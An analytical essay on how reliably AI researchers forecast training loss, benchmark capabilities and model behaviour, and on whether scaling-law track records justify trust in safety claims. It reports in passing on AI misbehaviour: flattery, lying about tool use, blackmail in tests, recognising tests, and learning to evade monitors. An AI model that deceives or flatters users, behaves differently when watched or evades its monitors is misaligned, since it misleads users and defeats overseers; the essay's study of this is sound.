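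Li and colleagues surveyed scaling research and found that scaling laws were fitted to anywhere from 4 data points to several hundred, with most fitted to fewer than 50. Someone who carried out two or three such studies in a year might therefore see about 100 final losses. The results can come quickly. The smallest Delphi runs used 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take about two hours at 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible speed for one modern processor.

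Most of this experience is with small models, though. Only 13 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. A researcher who knows small models well but has to judge a very large one is predicting beyond their past experience, which Hogarth and colleagues class as a wicked setting. Developers partly address this problem by registering a forecast for the large run and checking it against the result, but even the richest companies can't afford a large run every week.

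For capabilities, the best count comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 61 evaluation reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, or about 16 a year. If we assume each report gave scores on 15 benchmarks, a researcher who read them all would see over 230 scores a year. But one model's scores tend to rise and fall together, so a strong new model may beat expectations on a dozen tests for a single reason. A researcher who counts these results as a dozen separate confirmations is relying on repetitive evidence, which Kahneman and Klein say makes people overconfident.

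Benchmarks also wear out. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 of them, from one month to nine and a half years old, and found that 29 were saturated: the best models scored so close to one another that the test no longer separated them. The researchers measured this with

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. To stop very large tests from dominating, SE is calculated as if a test with n questions had only √n questions.

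That choice greatly affects the result. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the top five models score between 89% and 90%. Its saturation is 0.95 (very high) if it is treated as having 100 questions, but below 0.01 (very low) if all 10,000 are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated saturation this way for their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The share of benchmarks that are saturated is therefore uncertain, but the finding that older ones tend to be more saturated is probably more reliable.

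A forecaster learns little from a test on which every new model gets nearly the same score. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.9% to 69.6% in under two years, so yearly forecasters got only two results from most of the test's useful life. They could still apply what they learned to similar tests, and the better forecasts for 2025 suggest that some did. Akhtar and colleagues point out that the top models sometimes bunch together at a low score until a new technique separates them again. A forecaster who concluded from such a plateau that the task was beyond language models would be wrong when the new technique arrived.

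Researchers get less feedback on behaviour than the number of conversations suggests. The four models in OpenAI's deployment simulation study came out between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a researcher with access to the company's data on 20 kinds of misbehaviour would see about 100 misbehaviour rates a year, 20 for each of five models. But one change in post-training can affect many of a model's rates together, so the researcher gets closer to five independent pieces of feedback than 100. Researchers outside the companies see only the data that the companies publish.

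The delay in feedback varies widely. OpenAI acted on GPT-4o's flattery within days, but took much longer to find the cause of the goblins. Measured rates of a behaviour are also ambiguous because they depend on the test questions. What researchers learn from one generation of models may not hold in the next, as with flattery in the Gemini models.

Researchers can still know a lot about a model's behaviour without being able to predict how it will change. Larrick and Feiler make a similar distinction for finance, where an expert can estimate what a company's shares are worth but can't reliably predict how the price will move. An experienced researcher could learn which kinds of misbehaviour are common in ChatGPT and which are rare, without knowing which rates were about to triple. The comparison isn't exact, because traders remove predictable price changes by acting on them, while developers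 do something similar only when they train away a fault they expect.

### A formula is not a hunch

The Delphi team's fitted formula predicted the final loss with an error of 0.2%. This shows that loss is regular enough for people to learn to predict, which meets the validity requirement for skilled intuition. It doesn't show that any particular researcher has learned to do so, or that someone could guess the final loss from the small runs nearly as accurately as the formula did.

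In other fields, formulas often do better than the experts they are based on. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated their judgements. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because people don't judge the same evidence the same way every time. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that formulas did better in 63 and people in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65.

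Kahneman and Klein think formulas have a clear advantage over people when cues are weak, because formulas apply them consistently, and when the environment is highly predictable, because people occasionally lapse. Forecasting loss within a fixed training recipe is close to the second case, so even a researcher with excellent intuition would do better to fit a curve.

Behaviour is nearer the other extreme, where a formula might help by combining weak cues consistently, as Chen and colleagues' formula did. But a formula needs a reliable measure of the outcome, a collection of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that it won't soon become obsolete. A developer that keeps changing its post-training may not have these.

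Forecasting loss still takes human judgement, because people decide which formula to fit, which models to train and when to stop searching for better settings. They get less feedback on these decisions than on the loss itself. Kaplan and colleagues could see little in their losses to suggest that their advice on model size was wrong, and another company published the correction two years later. So expertise can be fractionated even within loss, the most predictable of the three targets. A team can predict loss well and still be wrong about how to divide its computing power.

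Intuition about how much evidence is enough seems to be especially unreliable. In an early study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes by intuition. Kahneman and Tversky advised them to calculate the sizes instead. People who fit scaling laws may have a similar problem, since most of the surveyed laws rest on fewer than 50 data points, and Lourie and colleagues needed far more runs than that to get an accurate law.

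### Why more tests can teach the wrong lesson

Developers can collect thousands of graded answers from a finished model in a day. This solves the shortage of feedback on behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it doesn't, researchers are learning from a setting that differs from the one they need to predict.

One kind of mismatch arises because testers leave out situations they haven't imagined. Another comes from the developers' own actions, as with the typhoid physician. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to those in blackmail tests, and anyone who saw only its results on those tests would have concluded that such training works very well. Google's accidental penalty and models that recognise tests can mislead researchers in the same way.

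Hogarth and colleagues point out that collecting more of the same results doesn't correct a systematic mismatch. It may make matters worse, because a researcher who has seen 10,000 good answers will probably feel surer than one who has seen 100. It is better to make the tests resemble real use, as OpenAI did by replaying real conversations.

Acting on a prediction can also keep people from learning whether it was right. Larrick and Feiler note that managers see how the people they hired turn out, but not the people they rejected, so they can't tell whether their reasons for rejecting people were good. Suppose the developers of Wren, the imaginary model, suspect that a batch of training data will make it deceptive, and remove the data. If Wren turns out honest, they can't tell whether the data would have made it deceptive. They could find out by training a second version on the full data and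 testing it privately, but that costs money, and a team preparing a release has little reason to spend it on a model it won't use.

### Doesn't everyday use give plenty of feedback?

Many researchers use language models all day, so they may have far more experience of behaviour than of loss. People with long experience can notice that a case is odd before they can say why, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the flattering GPT-4o update. Kahneman and Klein count this ability as a mark of real expertise. Heavy use is a reasonable way to learn a model's tone, its common mistakes and which tasks need checking, because these come up constantly and the user often finds out quickly what went wrong.

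Everyday use is much less informative about uncommon behaviour. A researcher who reads 50 replies every working day will read 2,500 in the ten weeks between releases. GPT-5.2 lied about its use of tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 207, so the researcher would meet one or two such lies from the older model and about five from the newer one. The researcher could easily attribute the difference to luck, even though the rate has tripled. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 replies, the researcher has about a 12% chance of seeing it in a year.

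Those figures assume that the researcher recognises every failure, but a researcher is unlikely to notice every case of dishonesty. If a model invents a search result and the user believes it, the user gets either no feedback or misleading feedback that all went well. People who use models mainly for programming also see little of how models talk to lonely or angry people, or to young teenagers. A researcher who is always polite might never find out how readily a model gives way to angry users.

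People also have to practise the specific judgement they want to improve. Larrick and Feiler describe how people stop improving when they repeat what they already do comfortably, even over thousands of hours. Someone who chats with a model is practising how to get good work out of it. To practise forecasting, they would have to write down what they expect a new model to do, then compare their prediction with a measured result. To learn how training shapes behaviour, they would need to see many examples of a training change paired with its effects. Using a released model shows them only the combined effects of many changes, most of which are secret.

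Doctors start from textbooks based on thousands of other people's cases, and Larrick and Feiler argue that such collective learning can make up for poor individual feedback. AI researchers can also read one another's results, but published work often omits details that readers need to learn from it. Even in scaling research, 15 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed didn't explain how parameters or computing operations were counted.

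Larrick and Feiler compare the kindest learning environment to a video game, where players make many attempts, see the results immediately and lose little when they fail. Chen and colleagues' collection of over 5,000 questions about the effects of training could give people, as well as AI forecasters, this kind of practice. A researcher who answered 20 a day and checked each result would get more scored predictions in a month than the five releases provide in a year. The questions cover only small fine-tuning runs and multiple-choice measures of behaviour, so the skill might not carry over to a commercial model with millions of users.

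## How good are researchers' own judgements when tested?

AI researchers have done poorly in the few direct tests of their unaided judgement. When experts had to pick the better of two research ideas without running any experiments, they did no better than chance. They seem much more skilled when they can run experiments and learn from each result. None of these tests involved forecasting the loss or behaviour of a new model.

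### Which idea will work better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They summarised each method without giving its results. The task was to predict which method did better on more of the original paper's benchmarks.

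Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers in language processing. The pairs covered five topics, such as reasoning and alignment, and five researchers judged each topic. The researchers had written 19 papers on average, and 68% had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the majority view of the five counted as the experts' answer. Wen and colleagues compared these answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a tool for finding related papers.

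| Who judged the 45 pairs | Correct | Expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% (22 pairs) | 50% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% (27 pairs) | About 69% |
| Trained system | 64.4% (29 pairs) | 50% |

The 60% figure may reflect luck rather than skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic using the scores on these same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average, or somewhat less if their guesses tended to agree.

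The experts sided with their group's majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps decide the majority. The experts' agreement is therefore only weak evidence that they share a professional sense of what works.

Despite these results, researchers may be right more than half the time about ideas in general. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as challenging, and their system did worse on them than on the full test of 1,585 pairs, where it was right 77% of the time. Published papers also leave out many ideas that fail badly, and experts may be good at rejecting those. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error on the majority's score is about 15 percentage points either way, and the system's seven-pair lead could be luck.

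The stronger finding is that a model could learn the task. GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the full test before training. Since it improved with training, the summaries must contain cues to which method won, although Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the system relies on superficial ones. They tested for several biases, such as a preference for newer or longer ideas, and found at most a slight one.

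The system was also right on 21 (64%) of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of these ideas. At that rate, one person working full time could test about 19 ideas a year and would need some 300 years to see 6,000 outcomes. People can also read about other researchers' results, but few will have practised guessing thousands of them and checking the answers.

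Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5, which was not trained specifically for the task. This supports the view that models can learn to predict outcomes, but the scores do not measure how well people would do.

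Wen and colleagues only paired methods from the same paper, because results from different papers may reflect different settings or data, while Mule and colleagues compared methods across papers. Most of Mule and colleagues' test ideas also came from the same years as the training ideas, so their main result is only partly a test of forecasting. They found that the trained models could also handle a separate set of more recent results from other fields.

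Even a high rate of agreement among experts doesn't show that their judgements are correct. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research. The team estimated human agreement at 77% on 92 pairs, after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and the team had kept only judgements made with strong confidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Nobody ran the proposed projects as part of the test, so the researchers may have agreed on which proposal was more appealing rather than which was better.

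### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different kind of judgement, how well experts plan experiments. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were given open-ended problems in AI research, eight in all, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. An expert described an experiment in words, an AI coding agent carried it out, and the expert used the result to plan the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor.

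AI models then attempted the same problems with the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing each side needed to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time.

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts would have needed less than three hours to match its 40 hours of work. This is good evidence that the experts were skilled, although the best current model is more skilled.

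This skill is different from predicting a result before running the experiment. An expert who wrongly expects a change to help finds out after one experiment and can drop the idea. A good final score may therefore depend as much on reading results carefully as on predicting them. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

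At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used only the best attempt. This makes Opus 5.5's lead more impressive but overstates what most researchers would have achieved. They also chose problems that software could score quickly and with little noise. When they withheld the scoring method from two AI models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by about half, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The experts didn't attempt this version, which is closer to much real research.

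Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction alone, but only with AI models. For each of 1,173 experiments, a model read the experiment's description and the earlier results from the same attempt, then predicted the score. Models' error is now halfway between that of a no-change forecast and the estimated minimum, which is above zero because repeated runs of the same experiment give different scores. The same questions would have been a good test of the experts' intuition.

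### The same question asked two ways

Long-range forecasts are harder to test, but researchers can check whether the answers are consistent with each other. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

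The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047, the date in the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The second group gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* notes that Grace meant "task" to include whole occupations. On that reading, the second date shouldn't be later than the first.

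Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The gap must therefore come mostly from how the questions were asked.

The wording may not be the only cause. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. Someone who had just given a late date for surgeons might then give a later date for all occupations. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Either explanation would make the answers less absurd, but forecasts that move by decades for such reasons don't reflect firm beliefs about when something will happen.

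*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same gap in a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Respondents predicted that full automation of labour was 122 years away, much later than machines that could do every task. The predicted date for full automation is also unstable, moving 48 years closer in a single year, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

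Survey answers can also depend on which number researchers ask for. In these surveys, half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a fixed year, and half gave the year in which it would reach a fixed probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reporting only the median year, and suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This range reflects the respondents' beliefs more faithfully, but it is too wide to be of much use for planning.

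### Coherent but possibly wrong

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047 or 2116. A coherence check can show that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong, but not that either is right. Someone who answered 2300 to both of Grace and colleagues' questions would be coherent and might still be wrong by centuries. Short-range accuracy in the 2022 forecasting tournament was also almost no help in deciding whose long-range views to trust.

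Later surveys have included questions that researchers can score sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the set from the third quarter of 2025, matching the forecast for 2030. The test's problems change, so scores on later sets could be lower.

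That error fits a wider pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated how fast progress would be. Company leaders tended to be slightly too optimistic. Experts' forecasts may therefore be useful for predicting the direction of progress even when their dates are wrong.

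### Are people too sure of themselves?

A forecaster can be wrong without being overconfident, if they gave other outcomes enough probability. The machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini set up a public exercise to measure forecasters' overconfidence. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he complains that many people hold very confident opinions about AI's future, and that five years earlier they would have been equally confident and completely wrong. This is his impression, not a measurement. He also objects that such opinions are usually too vague to refute.

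Carlini's exercise has about 30 questions with checkable answers. Participants answer half of them with the probability that something will happen, and the rest with a range that they are 90% sure will contain the answer. Each January from 2026 to 2030, his site is due to email participants their forecasts and tell them how accurate those forecasts have been.

Suppose someone gives 15 ranges and is 90% confident in each. If that confidence is accurate, they should miss about 1.5 times on average. They would miss three or more times about 18% of the time by luck, but five or more times only about 1% of the time, so five misses would be a strong sign of overconfidence. This assumes the questions are independent, but a single unexpected advance could push several answers outside their ranges at once.

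The exercise is a good way for individuals to learn how far they can trust their own confidence. It is less suitable for judging AI researchers as a group, because anyone can take part and answer as few questions as they like. Overconfidence also varies with the subject. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, respondents' 80% ranges were about right for benchmark scores but much too narrow for revenue.

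### The missing study

Most of this evidence concerns capabilities. Given a difficult set of paired methods, experts could not tell which method in a pair would score higher, and they have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. The closest test for loss is TasteVal, which includes problems in pretraining language models, but it measures how efficiently people improve a model rather than how well they predict its final loss.

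There is even less evidence about how well researchers predict behaviour. Some of Wen and colleagues' pairs of techniques concerned alignment, but choosing the more effective technique is different from predicting how often a new model will flatter or deceive its users. Chen and colleagues' test does involve predicting how training changes behaviour, but the published scores are for AI models and a formula, not people.

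The missing study would have the same researchers forecast the loss, test scores and behaviour of the same new model, giving both a number and a range for each. It would need to cover several models, because one unusual release could make all the forecasters seem better or worse than they are.

Having the same people forecast every target would show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the targets and how much from the different people who usually forecast them. It would also show whether the researchers who are best at judging loss judge behaviour any better than their colleagues do.

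## Does success with scaling laws lend credibility to claims about behaviour and safety?

A good record with scaling laws is only weak evidence that a researcher is right about how advanced AI will behave. It shows that the researcher can extend a regular curve, which people can do without knowing much about flattery or deception in AI models. Prominent essays that mention such a record mostly use it to support claims about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Readers may then also trust claims about behaviour, which the record does little to support.

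### Who makes the argument?

Some researchers correctly predicted that AI models would keep improving as developers made them bigger, at a time when many experts disagreed. Some people infer that these researchers must understand AI better than their critics do, and that we should therefore believe them when they say that advanced AI will be dangerous, or that developers can make it safe. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people who were right about improvement understand AI in general.

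*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) comes close to making this argument. Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, writes that a few hundred insiders who were once called crazy correctly predicted the advances of the past few years because they "trusted the trendlines". Near the end, he asks readers to consider that these people may be right about superintelligence too, since they "invented and built this technology". But he also says it "remains to be seen" whether they are right about the next few years.

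Aschenbrenner gives separate reasons for his claims about behaviour. He is optimistic about alignment partly because models often generalise from their training in harmless ways, though he warns against assuming the same of vastly superhuman systems. He also gives the people he calls "doomers" a lot of credit for their prescience about AI, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to trust their current thinking, which he dismisses as "ossified".

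Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, helped discover scaling laws. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses that history to argue that AI could be better than people at almost everything within a few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that his concerns follow from this belief about timing. But he doesn't use the scaling record to predict behaviour. He calls AI systems "unpredictable and difficult to control", and gives flattery, deception and blackmail as examples.

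Amodei appeals to experience of building models, rather than success with scaling laws, when he argues against people who think disaster is inevitable. He writes that "people who don't build AI systems every day are wildly miscalibrated" about how hard it is to predict AI behaviour from first principles. This experience is more relevant to behaviour than a loss forecast is. However, he concludes from it that behaviour is hard to predict, which is a reason to doubt confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

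Amodei again separates the two kinds of prediction in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes, "We could see clearly where the exponential was going," but says it was less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. His company, Anthropic, made much the same point in 2023. *Core views on AI safety* describes how some of the company's founders developed scaling laws, then says that predicting the safety of future systems "seems even harder" than predicting how AI will behave in the near future.

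In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI argued that forecasting a model's capabilities before training can help developers make decisions about safety. Readers can accept this claim about the usefulness of forecasts without trusting OpenAI's judgement about behaviour.

Readers can easily miss these distinctions. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed "Trust the trendlines" first among ten takeaways from an essay that also covers alignment, spying and war, though it warned that Aschenbrenner relies on a lot of speculation.

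### How much should a good record count?

Bayes' rule shows how far a record should change our minds. Suppose that two kinds of researcher can forecast loss well. One has general foresight, meaning good judgement about AI that extends to its behaviour. The other has only a narrow skill at fitting curves. The rule is

odds after = odds before × P(record | general foresight) / P(record | narrow skill),

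where the odds are those of general foresight against narrow skill, and each P is the probability that a researcher of that kind would have such a record. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, even odds become 0.9 to 0.8. The chance that the researcher has general foresight rises from 50% to about 53%.

The effect on any particular claim is even smaller. Suppose researchers with general foresight are right about behaviour 70% of the time, and those with only the narrow skill are right 50% of the time. We would give this researcher's claim a 60% chance of being true before seeing the record, and a 60.6% chance afterwards.

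These probabilities are invented, but the result will be similar whenever a narrow skill is almost enough to produce the track record. That seems to be true of predicting loss, which can be done mostly by fitting a formula.

More successes of the same kind would add little, because a method that works once will probably work again on similar models, whether or not the researchers using it have general foresight. If ten good loss forecasts were independent evidence, each would multiply the odds of general foresight by 1.125, and together they would raise its chance to 76%.

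Early believers in scaling could reply that predicting the trend would continue was harder than fitting a curve to it. In 2019, according to Anthropic, it still seemed possible that difficulties with logical reasoning or long-term memory would slow or halt progress. If a researcher with only the narrow skill had a 0.3 chance of predicting this correctly, the calculation gives 75% instead of 53%.

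However, an enthusiast who always expects rapid progress would have made the same prediction without any special insight into behaviour. Some people will also have been right by luck. If 1,000 people each make a bold prediction about technology that has a 5% chance of coming true, about 50 will look prescient, and we are most likely to read the next essays by those people.

### Which records would tell us more?

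We can use the same rule to work out which other records would be useful. The probabilities in this table are again illustrative, and every row starts from even odds.

| Record | Probability with general foresight | Probability with narrow skill | Chance of general foresight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecasts of loss | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Poor forecasts of loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Good forecasts of new capabilities | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
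| Good forecasts of changes in behaviour | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Poor forecasts of changes in behaviour | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |

A record of successful predictions is evidence of general foresight if people with only a narrow skill would rarely have such a record. It matters little that people with general foresight would often lack one too. Training loss is so predictable that failing to forecast it would damage a researcher's credibility more than succeeding would help.

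Correctly predicting that behaviour won't change is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because someone with no skill could often do the same. Beating a no-change forecast on several new models after their developers had changed the post-training would be much stronger evidence.

Bets are useful because the two sides commit to different outcomes. Aschenbrenner recounts that in January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on Caplan's economics midterms by 2029. GPT-3.5 had just got a D, but two months after the bet GPT-4 got an A. This is better evidence of Barnett's judgement about capabilities than a good loss forecast would be, though it is only one bet and it wasn't about behaviour. Caplan had won every public bet he had made before this one, so a good record on one subject may not carry over to another.

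The track record of scaling laws can't settle a dispute about safety between people who both accept that record. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both trust the trend in capabilities, but Aschenbrenner is "incredibly bullish" about the technical problem of alignment, while Amodei stresses how many strange things can go wrong.

Worry about behaviour doesn't depend on expecting rapid progress, either. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be only one or two years away. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to him, gives less than a 10% chance that AI as powerful as he describes will arrive by the end of 2027. Yet it argues that the danger is greater than Amodei thinks, because power is useful for almost any goal and a sufficiently advanced AI would outgrow the messy, humanlike psychology of today's models. Accurate forecasts of training loss aren't evidence for or against that argument.

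### Expertise outside its field

Philosophers have studied the problem of experts who judge matters outside their field, which Ballantyne (2019) calls "epistemic trespassing" in his paper *Epistemic Trespassing*. He thinks it is so common that people should be more modest. One of his examples, quoted in *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, is the chemist Linus Pauling, who promoted high doses of vitamin C. When medical researchers concluded from studies that the treatment didn't have the effects he claimed, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

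In Ballantyne's account, trespassers lack either the relevant evidence or the skills to interpret it well. A researcher who has studied only loss lacks much of the evidence about behaviour. Some of the skills carry over, such as designing experiments and estimating errors, but a researcher can't learn from loss curves how to tell whether a model is deceiving a user or has recognised a test. Because experts are often skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, the researcher may not notice where their expertise ends.

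The comparison with Pauling is imperfect, because medicine had trials that could show he was wrong. The science of AI behaviour is less well established, and the best forecasting methods have beaten simple baselines only modestly or not at all. So a scaling researcher who gives an opinion about behaviour isn't contradicting specialists with a much better record.

Trespassing can also be justified. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the skills and evidence to judge a matter more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that such outsiders need a good sense of how and to whom to defer, by which they mean taking other people's opinions and the state of the debate very seriously. For a scaling researcher, this would include listening to people who measure flattery and deception.

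*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises another objection, about who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Those boundaries are unclear here. Anthropic's founders went from studying scaling laws to running a company that trains and tests models' behaviour, so they are hardly trespassing when they discuss it. But their credibility on behaviour then comes from the later work, and we should judge them by how well that work has turned out.

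Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *So far, bigger and bigger language models have proven more and more capable*, doubt that the success of scaling laws supports predictions even about capabilities, let alone behaviour. Many people expect scaling to continue because the laws have been so reliable, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a complete misinterpretation, since the laws "only quantify the decrease in perplexity", while users care about new abilities. Lourie and colleagues later found irregular trends on most tasks, which gives this argument some support. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling perplexity more or less irrelevant to users, because loss helps developers forecast many test scores.

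People also now use "scaling law" more broadly. Kaplan and colleagues meant a formula for loss, whereas Amodei writes that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in "general cognitive capabilities", and that models get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill. This is a fair description of broad averages, but many individual tasks improve less regularly. Anyone who believes the broader claim because loss forecasts have been precise is already relying on success at a different and easier problem.

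### What early believers got right

Some people who trusted scaling also made claims that went far beyond loss, including a few about behaviour. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner advised developers not to train models against the tools that monitor them, because the models might learn to evade the tools. OpenAI and Google later reported effects of this kind. A few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, he also thought it plausible that developers would reach human-level AI with systems that "think out loud".

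In 2023, Anthropic listed flattery among the faults it expected to become more important as AI systems spread and grew more powerful. Two years later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Anthropic also suggested that some problems might appear only once models were "smart enough to understand their place in the world". Models that recognise when they are being tested are arguably an early example.

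These successes deserve more weight than a loss forecast, but less than they first seem to. They come from long documents that anyone can now search for claims that turned out well. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic gave these claims probabilities, and the prediction that flattery would matter more as more people used AI was unlikely to be wrong. Aschenbrenner's warning about monitoring was also based on how reinforcement learning works, so it supports that kind of reasoning more than it supports trusting trendlines.

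A fair grader would list every checkable claim before looking at the outcomes. Some claims would be hard to grade. Aschenbrenner wrote that AI would "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026, which is true on many exams but much less clear for whole jobs. He also called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that date hasn't arrived.

A good record of predicting capabilities is more relevant to some dangers than to others. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tend to know more that could help someone make a biological weapon. Someone who forecasts capabilities well therefore deserves some credence when predicting misuse, although safeguards also affect the risk. Whether a model will deceive its developers or resist their control depends much more on its dispositions.

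In a June 2026 essay, Amodei describes the threat to cybersecurity from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, then writes in a single sentence that biological risks may soon follow and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". The trend in capabilities supports the warning about biology better than the one about autonomy, which requires evidence about how models behave.

The methods of scaling research may transfer to behaviour and safety better than its results do. Researchers measure something in small models, extend the pattern and check their forecast on a larger one. Anthropic describes its safety research in similar terms, as constant testing against a source of "ground truth". Jones and colleagues applied this approach to rare harmful replies. We can have some confidence in their method because they tested it on behaviour, and that confidence doesn't depend on whether they had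 ever forecast a model's loss.

### Forecasts inside safety frameworks

AI companies also rely on forecasts in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a model needs before the company develops or releases it. In 2023, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and it later adopted a framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a rule reduces the need for prediction, because the company doesn't have to know in advance when a model will become dangerous, as long as it notices in time.

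"In time" still requires a forecast, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose that Wren, the imaginary model, can complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, and its developers would consider eight-hour tasks dangerous. That threshold is three doublings away. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, the developers have 21 months, but if it doubles every four months, they have 12. Safeguards that take 15 months to build would be ready six months early in the first case and three months late in the second.

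The developers also have to know how close Wren already is to a threshold. Scores depend heavily on the test set-up, so a company that tests a model with basic tools may place it well below a threshold that it can cross when other people give it a better set-up. Outsiders in the AI Digest survey also did not do well at predicting whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings.

A company also has to guess which dangers to test for. Amodei admits that Anthropic has run into this problem several times with voluntary frameworks such as its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, he writes, requirements that hardly matter may well take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% figure seems to be illustrative rather than measured. Anthropic's experience is still useful evidence because its founders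 helped discover scaling laws and expected rapid progress, yet failed to anticipate some of the main risks.

Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 would apply a similar approach to the whole industry. Independent testers would examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

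This proposal assumes that computing power identifies the models worth testing, though it doesn't require anyone to predict when a dangerous model will arrive. The assumption may not hold in future, because better post-training can make models of a given size much more capable, as Zhang and colleagues found for mathematics. A threshold that catches every dangerous model today could later miss a smaller one trained with better methods.

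The proposal also assumes that its four dangers are the right ones, and Amodei acknowledges that laws are much harder to change than company policies. The proposal further assumes that tests before release show what a model will do afterwards. That assumption is more reasonable for cyberattacks, where testers can see whether a model breaks into a practice network, than for loss of control, where a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

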